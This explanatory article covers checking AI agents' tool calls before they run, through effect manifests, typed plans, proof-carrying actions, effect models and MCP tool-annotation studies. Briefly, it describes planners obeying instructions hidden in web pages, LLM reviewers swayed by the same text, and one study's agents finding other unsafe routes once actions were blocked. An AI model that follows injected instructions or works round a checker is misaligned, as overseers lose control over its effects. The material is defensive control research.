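# Checking what an AI planner is about to do: typed plans, effect manifests and proof-carrying actions

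## What is being checked, and why checking can be easier than planning

Effect checking is a way to control AI systems that act through software tools. Before a proposed step runs, a small program reads a machine-readable description of what the step will change, and blocks the step if the change would break a rule. The idea comes from older computer science work in which an untrusted producer supplies a result along with evidence that a simple program can test. Researchers now apply it to AI agents because these agents delete files, send messages and make payments, and because nobody can examine a large language model and establish in advance that every action it requests will be acceptable.

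### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs surrounding software to turn some of that text into operations. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema of the arguments it takes. The model writes a request, such as a call to a deletion tool with a file path. The software runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) contrasts this step-by-step loop with a plan-then-execute design, in which the model writes the whole sequence of steps before its tools bring in any outside data, and a simpler component carries out the steps. In both designs, a check can run between the request and the operation.

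The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, specifies the format of the messages an application uses to ask a server for its list of tools, call a tool and receive the result. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July.

The *planner* is the AI system that decides which steps to take. The *checker* (some papers call it a verifier) is the smaller program that accepts or rejects a proposed plan or action before it runs. Its decision does not rely on the planner being well-intentioned or competent, since the planner may have made a mistake or followed an instruction that someone hid in a web page. A *tool* is an operation that the planner can request, and an *effect* is any change that an operation makes outside the planner's own computation.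 Sending data out counts as an effect even if nothing on the machine changes. A *rule* is a formal statement of what must hold. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as determining whether π ⊨ φ, which means that the plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the property φ.

### An invented example: archiving forty log files

Suppose a small company runs a web service on its own server, whose disk is filling up. A planner running on another firm's machines proposes to archive 40 log files, 6 GB in all, from `/srv/app/logs` to a storage bucket (a named container for files at a cloud provider) and then delete the originals. The checker runs on the company's server.

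| Step | Effects that a local checker would want to see |
|---|---|
| List the directory and select 40 files | File names and sizes leave the server, because the planner is remote |
| Copy each file to the bucket | 6 GB of log data leaves the server for one named bucket; 40 new objects appear there and replace no existing ones; the storage bill rises |
| Compare a checksum of each copy with one of its original | No files change; the results of the comparison go to the planner |
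| Delete the originals | Exactly these 40 paths disappear, each only after its copy has matched |

The list must also end by stating that nothing else changes. Otherwise, a description that names 40 deletions would still be accurate if the plan made a 41st. The copying deserves as much attention as the more obviously dangerous deletions, because if the wrong people can read the bucket, no later step can undo the exposure.

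### Manifests, typed plans and proofs

The planner can describe its proposal in several forms, which divide the work differently between planner and checker. One form is an *effect manifest*, a machine-readable list of effects attached to a step or plan. For the log job, the planner would submit its calls and list, for each one, the paths it will read or delete and the bucket it will write to. The checker compares every entry with the rules, for instance that deletions stay under `/srv/app/logs` and that data goes only to approved buckets. This comparison is easy but proves little by itself, because the planner wrote the list and may have left effects out. The checker must also establish that the calls can have no effects outside the list. To do this, it needs an *effect model* of each tool, a formal description of every result the tool may have from a given starting state.

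With a *typed plan*, the planner writes a short program in a language whose type rules limit the data and effects each step may use. The checker works out the program's effects for itself. For example, the deletion tool might accept only a value of the type "matched copy", which only the comparison step can produce. A program that deletes before comparing then fails the check, whatever explanation the planner gives.

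A *proof-carrying action* is a requested tool call with a proof that it follows the rules. The checker uses the rules, the tool's effect model and what it can observe of the current state to work out what must be proved. It then checks that the planner's proof establishes this, and never searches for a proof itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop and adds one such proof to each call.

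### Where the saving comes from

Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in turn takes 23 divisions, since the smallest factor, 83, is the twenty-third prime. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, the planner has to work out what is filling the disk, which files can go and where to put them. Checking that the 40 paths it chose lie inside one directory takes 40 comparisons, however long it spent choosing them.

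Programmers have used this asymmetry for decades to guard against their own mistakes. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that take an input x and return both an output y and a *witness* w. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. For example, Euclid's method finds that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21, and an extended version also returns −2 and 5 as a witness. The checker can confirm the answer without running Euclid's method, by checking that 21 divides both inputs and that 21 = −2 × 252 + 5 × 105. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

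Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, adopted this practice because of a bug. In 1991 they added a program to their software library that tests whether a graph, a network of points and connecting lines, can be drawn on a flat surface without crossings. The underlying algorithm was known to be correct. But in 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing without crossings of a graph that the program had declared undrawable, and they needed some days to find the error. They then made the program justify both answers. For "yes" it returns an embedding, a record of how the lines are arranged around each point. For "no" it returns a piece of the graph that has one of two forbidden shapes. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every undrawable graph contains such a piece, but to check a "no" the user needs only the much easier fact that a graph containing one cannot be drawn without crossings. The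 program had to do extra work to produce these justifications. The original version took time proportional to the graph's size, while the first version that justified its answers took time proportional to the square of the size. An equally fast version came only later.

Proof-carrying code extends the same division of labour to whole programs from untrusted sources. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a host, such as an operating system kernel, that publishes a safety policy setting out which operations a foreign program may perform and under what conditions. From the program's instructions, the producer computes a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose proof guarantees that the program obeys the policy. For an instruction that loads a value from memory, for example, the formula requires that the program be allowed to read that address. The producer proves the formula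 and ships the proof with the machine code. The host computes the formula again from the code it received, so the producer cannot substitute a proof of an easier formula. If the proof is valid, the host can run the program any number of times without further checks. If an attacker alters the package in transit, it either fails the check or contains a program that still obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that tell a kernel which network traffic an application wants. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once, and the filters then ran faster than those produced with other safety techniques. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. Someone has to supply an invariant for every loop, a statement that remains true on each pass, and Necula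 calls finding adequate invariants very difficult in general. The packet filters had no loops, so they needed no invariants. Necula doubted that proving finished programs would scale to realistic sizes, and placed more hope in compilers that build the proof while they translate the program. Typed plans follow similar reasoning, since the planner writes in a language that makes the evidence easy to produce. Agent plans are also short. A plan with four steps over 40 files is a small program, and its only loop runs through a list of known length.

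Checking is not guaranteed to be easy. Necula describes its advantage as resting on the intuition that checking a proof is much easier than generating one. Some true statements may have only very long proofs, and if a planner cannot find a proof, the checker will refuse its action even if the action is harmless.

### What an accepted check establishes

An easy check establishes only the statement it checks. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that the product is 8,051, but it does not show that anyone needed the factors of that number. A proof that a packet filter reads only permitted memory does not show that the filter selects the right packets. In the log example, if no rule covers how long the company must keep the files, the checker will accept a plan to delete files that an auditor will want next month.

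Unlike the checker for greatest common divisors, which has every number it needs, an agent's checker also has to work from a prediction of what the tool will do, because it must decide before the call runs. Necula's safety theorem also concerns a model, an abstract machine that stands for one make of processor, but a processor has a fixed and documented set of instructions. The company in the example may know its storage service only through the provider's manual. If the effect model omits that the bucket forwards each new object to a partner firm, a checker that works perfectly will still allow the disclosure.

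The rules can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a standard formal planning language had the right meaning. Rejecting an unsafe action also doesn't supply a better plan. In one study they review, blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks finished both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of agents handling transactions, and its result may not apply to other work, but it is a good reason to count completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

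### A second AI or a person as the judge

Many systems ask another language model to review the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues list this as one possible verifier, and advise giving the reviewer a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's to make it less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. The reviewer can consider questions that no formal rule covers, such as whether the user meant *these* logs. But its approval is still an opinion, and if it reads the same web pages and emails as the planner, a hidden instruction can reach both. Persuasive text doesn't affect the verdict of a checker with fixed rules, and anyone can rerun the checker and get the same result.

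The other familiar safeguard is a person's approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to deny one, but the protocol's overview says that it cannot enforce its own consent principles. If the planner handles each file separately, the log job takes one listing, 40 copies, 40 comparisons and 40 deletions, or 121 requests for approval, and hardly anyone reads the hundredth as carefully as the first. Ciliberto and colleagues also object that approving every action defeats much of the purpose of delegation. People do better work on fewer, more important tasks, such as writing the rules, approving one manifest for the whole job, or deciding the few irreversible cases that the rules leave open.

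### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the log example it contains:

- the checker's own code, along with the operating system and hardware under it;
- the rules, which have to express what the company actually wants;
- the effect models of the listing, copying, comparing and deleting tools;
- the checker's information about the current state, such as which files exist and who can read the bucket;
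- *mediation*, the arrangement by which every effect must pass through the checker's gate (a planner with its own password to the bucket could simply go round it);
- the software that carries out an accepted call, which must run that call and no other.

The list excludes the planner, its manifest, its proof and any program that helped find the proof. An error in any of these should lead to a refusal, not a forbidden effect.

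In Necula's proof-carrying code, the host needs to trust only a simple proof checker and the soundness of its own policy. He estimates that a plain implementation of the proof-checking rules takes a couple of pages of code. A checker for an AI agent can be about as simple, but the effect models it relies on cannot, because they grow with every tool the planner may call. A mistake in one of these models can void the guarantee even if every check passes.

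## Describing what each tool can change

The log job makes changes with two tools. `upload(path, bucket)` copies a file to a storage bucket, and `delete(path)` removes a file from the server. Before a checker can evaluate either call, someone has to write down what the call can do. AI researchers first needed such descriptions around 1970, for programs that planned robots' movements, and their notation is still the easiest place to start.

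### Add lists and delete lists

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presents a planning program of the same name, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements and searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the current set to one from which it can prove the goal. In an earlier technical note with the same title, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe an operator by a name with parameters, a precondition and two lists of effects. The *delete list* holds statements that may stop being true, and the *add list* holds statements that become true. When the robot goes from a to y, STRIPS removes "the robot is at a" from the set and adds "the robot is at y". It assumes that a true statement on neither list stays true.

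In this notation, the log tools look like this:

```
delete(path)
  precondition:  exists(path)
  delete list:   exists(path)
  add list:      (empty)

upload(path, bucket)
  precondition:  exists(path), bucket_exists(bucket)
  delete list:   (empty)
  add list:      stored(path, bucket)
```

Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which edits a set of statements during planning, from the routine it represents, which moves the robot. An effect model is separate from its tool in the same way, and the notation does not guarantee that the model matches what the tool does.

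A symbolic link, a directory entry that redirects to another path, can make them disagree. Suppose `/srv/app/logs/2025` is a link to `/srv/app/orders`. A call to delete `/srv/app/logs/2025/07.log` then removes `/srv/app/orders/07.log`. The path in the call ceases to exist, as described, but so does the second path, which is in neither list. A checker that compares only the text of the path with the rule "deletions stay under `/srv/app/logs`" will accept the call.

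Links also affect uploads. If `/srv/app/logs/app.log` is itself a link to a file of passwords, most programs that open it will read the passwords, and the bucket will receive them under the name `app.log`. Deleting `app.log` on a Unix-like system, however, removes only the link and leaves the password file in place.

### Preconditions, postconditions and frame clauses

A *tool contract* specifies what must be true before a call and what is guaranteed to be true afterwards (the postcondition). The postcondition can relate new values to old ones, which is hard to do with add and delete lists. In the contracts below, `files` maps each real location on the disk to its contents, `objects` maps each bucket and object name to the stored contents, and `sent` records what has left the server and where it went. A prime marks the value after the call.

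```
delete(path)
  let p = path with its directory links followed
  requires  files has an ordinary file at p
  ensures   files' = files without p
  frame     objects' = objects
            sent' = sent, plus the reply to the planner
            nothing else changes

upload(path, bucket)
  let p = path with all links followed
      k = the last part of path
  requires  files has an ordinary file at p, and bucket exists
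  ensures   objects'[bucket, k] = files[p]
            sent' = sent, plus files[p] to bucket,
                    plus the reply to the planner
  frame     files' = files
            every other object stays the same
            nothing else changes
```

The contracts refer to the location p, so the checker must apply its rules to p as well, and it needs trustworthy information about the links on the disk to determine p. The upload contract also covers a problem that was missing from the add list. If the bucket already has an object named k, the new contents replace it. Two of the 40 files might both be named `access.log` in different subdirectories, and the second copy would then overwrite the first. If the plan compares each copy right after its upload, both comparisons succeed, and the later deletions destroy the only remaining version of one file.

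Each contract ends with a *frame clause*, which states that everything not listed as changed stays the same.

### Several possible results

These contracts describe calls that succeed. A call can also fail partway, as when a network connection drops during an upload, so one starting state may lead to several results. A more general model describes a call's effects as a relation M, the set of pairs (s, s′) such that a call starting in state s may produce state s′.

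```
(s, s') is in M_delete when the frame clause holds and either
  done:      files' = files without p
  refused:   files' = files

(s, s') is in M_upload when the frame clause holds and either
  complete:  objects' = objects with files[p] stored at (bucket, k)
             sent' = sent, plus all of files[p]
  cut off:   objects' = objects
             sent' = sent, plus some first part of files[p], or nothing
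```

In both upload cases, `sent'` also includes any reply to the planner. An error message doesn't prove that the upload was cut off, because the connection may fail after the service has stored the object but before its reply arrives. A cut-off upload also matters for confidentiality, because the provider may have received most of a file that never appears in the bucket.

*Reasoning About Actions* proposes a single logical language for describing an action's direct, indirect and nondeterministic effects, and the conditions under which it can run. The notation matters less than whether the person describing the tool has thought of every result, and the classical planning literature identifies three reasons why doing so is hard.

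### The frame problem

Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, credit John McCarthy with first recognising the *frame problem*, the difficulty of indicating everything that does not change when an action happens. In ordinary logic, a statement about the state before an action implies nothing about the state after it. Nilsson and Fikes describe an earlier planner, by Green, that needed axioms for the relations each operator left unchanged, such as one stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. If a box's position mattered later in the plan, the program might have to prove after every move that the box was still there. With four tools and 50 kinds of fact, a designer could need up to 200 such axioms.

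STRIPS avoids them by taking the update out of the logic. A separate mechanism carries every unlisted statement forward, and the program uses theorem proving only to answer questions about one state at a time. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, found a way to get the same economy inside the logic. Brachman and Levesque (2005) work through a solution of this kind with breakable objects. They collect every way in which an object can become broken: someone drops it and it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it. They also collect every way in which it can stop being broken, which here is only repair. They then assume that both collections are complete. For the existence of a file p, the same procedure gives

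exists(p) after action a ⟺ a creates p, or (p existed before and a does not delete p).

One such definition per kind of fact replaces the separate axioms for each pair of action and fact. The 50 kinds of fact now need 50 definitions, from which it follows by ordinary deduction that an upload leaves the original in place.

Reiter's full title describes his solution as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". According to *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, it applies when the known effect axioms cover all the ways a change can come about. A designer can stipulate this for an invented world of boxes and bombs, but for a real tool, completeness is a claim about software that needs evidence.

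### Indirect effects

The *ramification problem*, a name that Ginsberg and Smith attribute to Finger, concerns what an action does change. A description of the action can't reasonably list every change, because direct effects have further consequences. In one of their examples, a living room has two air ducts, and a plant stands on one of them. Anything on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. If a robot moves the television onto the free duct, the only listed effect is the television's new position. The blocked duct and the stuffy room follow from the general constraints.

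STRIPS dealt with part of this. It could store a derived statement, such as "these two boxes are next to each other", with the position statements that supported it. If an operator deleted one of those supporting statements, STRIPS dropped the derived statement too. This removes outdated conclusions, but predicting the stuffy room also requires a description of what the new position causes.

Ginsberg and Smith compute the result as the nearest possible world, which keeps as many old facts as the listed effect and the constraints allow. This saves the author a great deal of writing, but the constraints don't determine which old facts to drop. Their definition allows a world in which both ducts are blocked and the room is stuffy, and also one in which the room stays fresh because the plant is no longer on its duct. Anybody can see which will happen, but a constraint that only rules out combinations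 of facts doesn't contain that information.

*Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* argues that such constraints are too weak for this purpose, and adds an explicit statement that something has *caused* a fact to be true or false. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* replaces the constraints with causal laws. Any resulting state must then differ as little as possible from the starting state, and every difference must have a cause.

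The direction of cause matters in the log example. Suppose the storage provider forwards each new object to a partner firm. An author might record this as the constraint "the bucket and the partner hold the same objects". A checker could then conclude that deleting an object from the bucket also removes the partner's copy, so a mistaken upload would be easy to undo. The causal law "a new object in the bucket causes a copy at the partner" doesn't support that conclusion.

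### Unlisted preconditions

Ginsberg and Smith trace the *qualification problem*, that a real action has an immense number of preconditions, to McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). For example, turning the key starts a car only if the car has fuel, a connected battery and sound wiring, and no potato is blocking the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties: the language may be unable to express some conditions, the full list may be too long to write, and checking it for every action may take too long. An upload can likewise fail because a password has expired, the bucket has reached its limit, the server's clock is wrong or the provider has an outage.

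A planner can assume that nothing unusual is wrong until it learns otherwise. McCarthy's *Circumscription* treats such conclusions as conjectures that the known facts include all the relevant ones. A program might act on the conjecture at once or look for further facts first. A checker that gives guarantees can't accept a dangerous plan on a conjecture, but it doesn't need the long list of preconditions either, because it can include failure in the effect model. `M_upload` covers an upload that is cut off for any reason, so the checker can test whether the rest of the plan is still acceptable after a failed upload. In the log job it is, because each deletion waits for a matching copy. For safety, then, the qualification problem is milder than the ramification problem, although the plan may still fail to archive anything.

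This works only if the failure case is accurate, and failure doesn't always mean that nothing happened. Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot that tries to move a block to a spot where another block stands. The moving block may stop or push the other aside, or one of them may be damaged. The constraint that two blocks cannot occupy one place doesn't determine which of these happens. With the potato, the engine may fail to start, or it may blow the potato out. Similarly, if a bucket can hold only one object under each name, an upload to a name already in use may fail or replace the older object. The constraint allows either result, so the company can learn which to expect only from the provider's documentation or a test.

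### Tools whose code nobody can see

Most of these remedies need an author who knows the tool completely. The company in the example can't see the code of its storage service, and many other tools are just as closed to the people who depend on them. Someone describing such a tool can still use the notation, include failures by writing "the call may stop at any point", and put documented indirect effects into causal laws. But they can't safely assume, as STRIPS and Reiter's solution both do, that the listed changes are the only ones.

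For a closed tool, the author of the effect model should reverse that default and assume that a fact may change unless something outside the tool keeps it fixed. If the deletion tool runs under an account that can write only inside `/srv/app/logs`, the frame clause for the rest of the disk depends on the operating system's permissions, so the company doesn't have to trust the tool's own description. The links are also less dangerous, because a redirected deletion of `/srv/app/orders/07.log` will fail.

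The company controls which data it sends to the provider, but it can't stop the provider from copying that data. A cautious model therefore treats an upload as disclosure to the provider and to anyone the provider might share the data with. If the company relies on a legal agreement to narrow that group, the agreement becomes part of the trusted base.

### Why a safe model includes too much

Let R be the tool's real behaviour, the set of all pairs (s, s′) that can occur. The effect model M is safe when R ⊆ M, meaning that every real result is also in the model. The checker accepts a call in state s only if every s′ with (s, s′) ∈ M obeys the rules. When M is safe, the real result is one of these s′, so it obeys the rules too. If M omits any real result, this argument fails.

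The argument also covers tools run in sequence. If R₁ ⊆ M₁ and R₂ ⊆ M₂, then running the two models in order can reach every state that running the two real tools in the same order can reach.

An exact model, with M = R, would be ideal, but few authors can be sure of having one. A model that also includes results that never occur is an *over-approximation*. STRIPS already tended towards over-approximation. Nilsson and Fikes accepted that its deletion rule would sometimes remove statements unnecessarily, because they wanted to guarantee that the new set of statements would be consistent if the old one was.

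A checker that uses a safe model will refuse some harmless actions. If the checker doesn't know which directories are links, the model must treat every file that the tool's account can reach as one that `delete` might remove. If the account can reach the order records, the checker refuses all 40 deletions, even if the directory contains no links. Once it can read the links, it can accept all 40. A model that allows every imaginable result is safe for any tool, but a checker that uses it will refuse every call that a rule might concern. People who meet too many needless refusals may loosen the rules or turn the checker off, so an imprecise model can reduce safety as well as convenience.

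Uncertainty also builds up over a plan. Each of the 40 uploads may be complete or cut off, which gives 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. The checker can avoid going through them one at a time by recording that each copy may or may not exist and relying on the comparison step to determine which is true. A plan that tests its own results can therefore pass even when the model is quite imprecise, but a plan that assumes success needs a model that rules out failure.

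### Changes that others make during the call

While an upload runs, the web service keeps writing to its logs, and an administrator may be working on the same server. The statement "nothing else changes" is then false even if the tool works perfectly. The frame clause should read "the tool changes nothing else", and the model should separately describe what other programs and people may do.

Let E be the set of changes that other programs and people may make, and let E* stand for any number of them in a row, including none. For a tool that acts in a single step, the checker considers every state s₁ that E* can reach from the observed state s, and every s₂ with (s₁, s₂) ∈ M. Each step from s₁ to s₂ must obey the rules. An upload reads a large file in several steps, so the model has to allow outside changes between them, and these may leave the copy with a mix of older and newer contents.

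Suppose the planner in the log job uploads `app.log`, confirms that the copy matches and then deletes the original. If the web service adds 200 lines between the comparison and the deletion, those lines are lost, even though every call met its contract. If E includes "the web service may add to any log that it has open", the checker will find this case and reject the plan. The planner can then limit itself to logs the service has closed. E contains no writes to those files, so the same sequence of steps passes.

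E is an assumption about what other users and programs do on the machine, so it also belongs to the trusted base. For example, E would be wrong if a nightly job compressed old logs and the model's author didn't know about it.

### How much detail to include

An accurate description can still be too vague to use. "Writes files" is true of the deletion tool, if writing includes removal, but it is equally true of a text editor. The possible descriptions of the deletions range from that phrase to an exact list of contents:

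| Description | What a rule can do with it | Consequence for the log job |
|---|---|---|
| Writes files | Allow or forbid the tool altogether | Permission to clean up logs also covers the order records |
| Deletes files under `/srv/app/logs` | Limit deletions to a directory | A 41st deletion passes if it is in the same directory |
| Deletes these 40 locations | Compare each call with a list | A 41st deletion fails, but the planner must choose its files before the check |
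| Deletes these 40 locations if their contents have these checksums | Protect files that have changed since the plan was made | A log that has grown stays on the disk, but something must read all 6 GB to compute the checksums |

MCP's optional labels for tools, such as read-only and destructive, are near the vague end of this range.

Each vaguer description is an over-approximation of the more precise ones, so a safe model can use any of them. The rules determine how much detail is worth including. The description must name directories if a rule distinguishes between them, but it can omit the time of day if no rule depends on it, which leaves the model's author with less to keep up to date.

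"Writes this path, at most 6 GB" is a useful description of an upload if the path is the name of an object in the bucket, because it limits the storage bill and protects other objects. But if the planner applies the 6 GB limit to each of the 40 uploads separately, the whole plan may send 240 GB. The limit has to apply to a running total, or each call needs its own smaller limit. A size limit also does very little for secrecy, since a file of passwords may take up only one kilobyte. To protect secrets, the description has to name the file the tool reads as well as the object it writes.

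An exact size can be too strict. If the manifest gives a log's exact length in bytes and the web service then adds a line, the description is false and the checker refuses the upload. An upper limit allows for ordinary growth.

### Who writes the manifest

The owner of a tool usually knows the most about it. Schrock (2026), in *The Agent Action Control Manifest*, proposes that each service publish a file at a standard web address that lists its consequential actions and the evidence of authorisation each requires. This manifest covers a whole service, whereas the effect manifests in the log example each cover one step or plan. For each action, the owner may add a preview of the effects with five entries: whether the action can be reversed, the most sensitive class of data it exposes or changes, a rough class of cost, the outside systems it affects, and whether a person must consent. In Schrock's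 example, the preview for a tool that releases payments describes the action as irreversible and high-cost, involving regulated data and affecting a ledger, the other party's bank and a settlement system.

A preview like this helps a person or a planner decide whether to go ahead, but a checker couldn't rely on it as an effect model. Schrock calls it advisory and forbids callers to infer that an action is safe because the manifest omits it, so the manifest has no frame clause. It is also the same for every call, so it gives a class of cost but no amount. The service has to check the actual amount and recipient against its own records before the payment goes through. For the `upload` tool, a single reversibility entry would have to cover both the stored object, which the company can delete, and the disclosure, which it can't take back. The entry for data would have to assume the most sensitive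 file anyone might upload.

The planner can be more specific, because it knows the arguments of the call. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that an agent submit a structured declaration with each action. The declaration contains the action's name, the goal, the type of reasoning behind the action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an assessment of whether a person should decide. A separate component records the declaration, then applies the access policy. After a permitted action runs, the component checks whether the action's name exactly matches the declared one.

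Sato's format has no field for effects, so a checker can't use it to determine what an action would change. The comparison of names would treat a payment of any amount as matching its declaration. One of the sample policies also permits an action if the agent declares a confidence of at least 0.8, which a mistaken or manipulated planner can do. Sato acknowledges that the declaration records intent without verifying it, and sees its value in accountability afterwards. The declaration is useful for an investigation, but a checker can't rely on it to decide whether to allow an untrusted planner's action.

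Both documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that circulate through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Both are proposals by individuals and have no standing as standards. Sato lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is only an aim. A draft lapses after at most six months unless a new version or a finished document replaces it, and each carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

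If a planner's manifest lists effects, a checker can compare it with the tool's effect model as well as with the rules. A mismatch with the model suggests that the planner got the tool's effects wrong or left some out.

A program that analyses code can write the description without relying on the owner's or the planner's account. It reads the tool's instructions and collects the operations that they might reach, much as the host in Necula's proof-carrying code computes its formula from the machine code it received. A sound analysis must include every branch that it can't rule out, so it over-approximates what the tool can change. If the tool builds a file path from text that arrives during the call, the analysis may show only that the tool writes to some file, and the author then needs to add a precondition that limits the path. The analysis can establish that `upload` sends one file to the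 provider's address, but not what happens next, because that depends on code that runs on the provider's machines. For that part of the effect model, the company has only the provider's documentation and what it can observe by trying the service.

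## Finding out whether tool descriptions are true

Most people who connect tools to an AI planner rely on the tool owners' descriptions, as the company in the log example does with its storage service. Several studies have measured how complete and accurate such descriptions are. They cover MCP tools because MCP's public registry lists thousands of servers that describe their tools in one format, and many of those servers have public code.

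### MCP's four labels

Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server has been able to attach four true-or-false labels, called annotations, to each tool. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for one of MCP's software kits, defines each label and gives the value a client program should assume if it is missing.

| Label | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
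| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't create, update or delete data in any system | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, and not only add things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy data, may do more harm if called again, and may contact anyone. The destructive and idempotent labels matter mainly for tools that are not read-only.

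Even accurate labels leave out much of what a checker needs. The tool that lists the log directory is read-only, but it still sends file names to the remote planner. An `upload` that never replaces an existing object only adds data, so its owner could correctly label it non-destructive, even though it discloses the file. The open-world label comes closest to covering disclosure, but according to a post about the labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026), "external" may mean anything beyond the local machine or beyond the corporate network. Two owners could therefore have good reasons to label the same upload tool differently.

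The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the maintainers' post, this wording settled a dispute during the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

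The post recommends that clients rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees, and suggests network controls or a sandbox for anyone who must be sure that a tool can't send data out. It also reports that most clients take installing a server to mean that the user trusts it. That is a weak test, since the user may have installed the server because of its description, and even an honest owner can get a label wrong.

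### What servers declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels that servers publish. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which then held 18,688 distinct servers, and requested a list of tools from each of the 9,234 that had a remote address. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so their figures describe what servers declare, not what the tools do.

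Across all the tools, 74.0 percent have at least one label, but the figure falls to 52.8 percent without one publisher, which supplies 45.0 percent of the tools (44,227) and sets all four labels on every one. The presence of a label is therefore poor evidence that anybody considered what the tool does.

The destructive label appears on 65.8 percent of tools, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the destructive label irrelevant. Only 12.9 percent of tools have a destructive label that applies, and 3.1 percent, or about 3,000 tools, are declared destructive. Both figures stay almost the same without the dominant publisher. More than 3.1 percent of tools may be able to destroy data, because 26.0 percent have no labels at all and a client should assume that those can.

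The census left out servers that users install on their own machines. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of these at random from 7,258 candidates and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 ran, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were unavailable. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of them (58.8 percent) had no labels.

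Of the servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, so labelling seems to depend more on the habits of a server's author than on the risks of each tool. Afsar had earlier found that 41.5 percent of tools lacked labels in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers make labelling look more common than it is. All 2,766 tools had valid schemas for their arguments, though. A client can generally rely on a server to specify the form of a call, because the call needs it to work, but has much less reason to expect the server to state the call's effects.

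### What the labels have no room for

Trofimov and Novikov also asked what information a client would need to keep a job's effects consistent when calls fail or the job stops halfway. Suppose a client sends a request to pay an invoice and receives no reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it treats the invoice as paid, the supplier may never receive the money, and if it requests a refund, it may get one for a payment that never happened. The client needs either a way to check the outcome or an identifier that lets the service recognise the second request as a repeat. The idempotent label indicates that repeating a call is safe but doesn't supply such an identifier, and none of the four labels describes a way to check the outcome.

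Problems can also arise when every call succeeds. In one of their examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It finds it has overspent and cancels the hotel, but the airline doesn't give refunds. To prevent this, the agent needed to know before booking whether it could cancel the flight, get a binding quote or place a temporary hold. The destructive label doesn't provide any of this information.

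The paper lists eight such failures and the capability that would prevent each one. Besides those already mentioned, the capabilities include tracking which effects depend on others, coordinating calls that change the same resource, and controlling who can see an effect before it is final. MCP's labels don't fully express any of them. A tool's owner can describe them in the text or provide them through the tool's arguments, but then whoever writes an effect model has to learn each tool's conventions.

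### Whether anyone asks before a destructive call

The specification leaves open whether the server or the client should let a person deny a call. The client can show a prompt before it sends the call. The server can use *elicitation*, a question that the client passes on to the user, but only if the client supports it.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code on both sides. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official registry, they estimated that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95 percent confidence interval 82 to 95). That 90 percent is made up of 20 percent that are labelled destructive and 70 percent that have no such label. In another 8.9 percent, the model can satisfy the check itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call. Fewer than 1 percent require an answer from a person or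 try to get one.

Language models classified the tools in this study, and two people checked a sample of 60 without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of the 60 tools.

The researchers also examined 41 popular open-source client programs. By default, 32 of them run an ordinary tool call without any approval step: 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 software kits for building agents. Another seven prompt the user, one uses a language model to decide, and OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the labels to decide. In the first two groups, 39 programs in total, a destructive label doesn't change whether the user sees a prompt.

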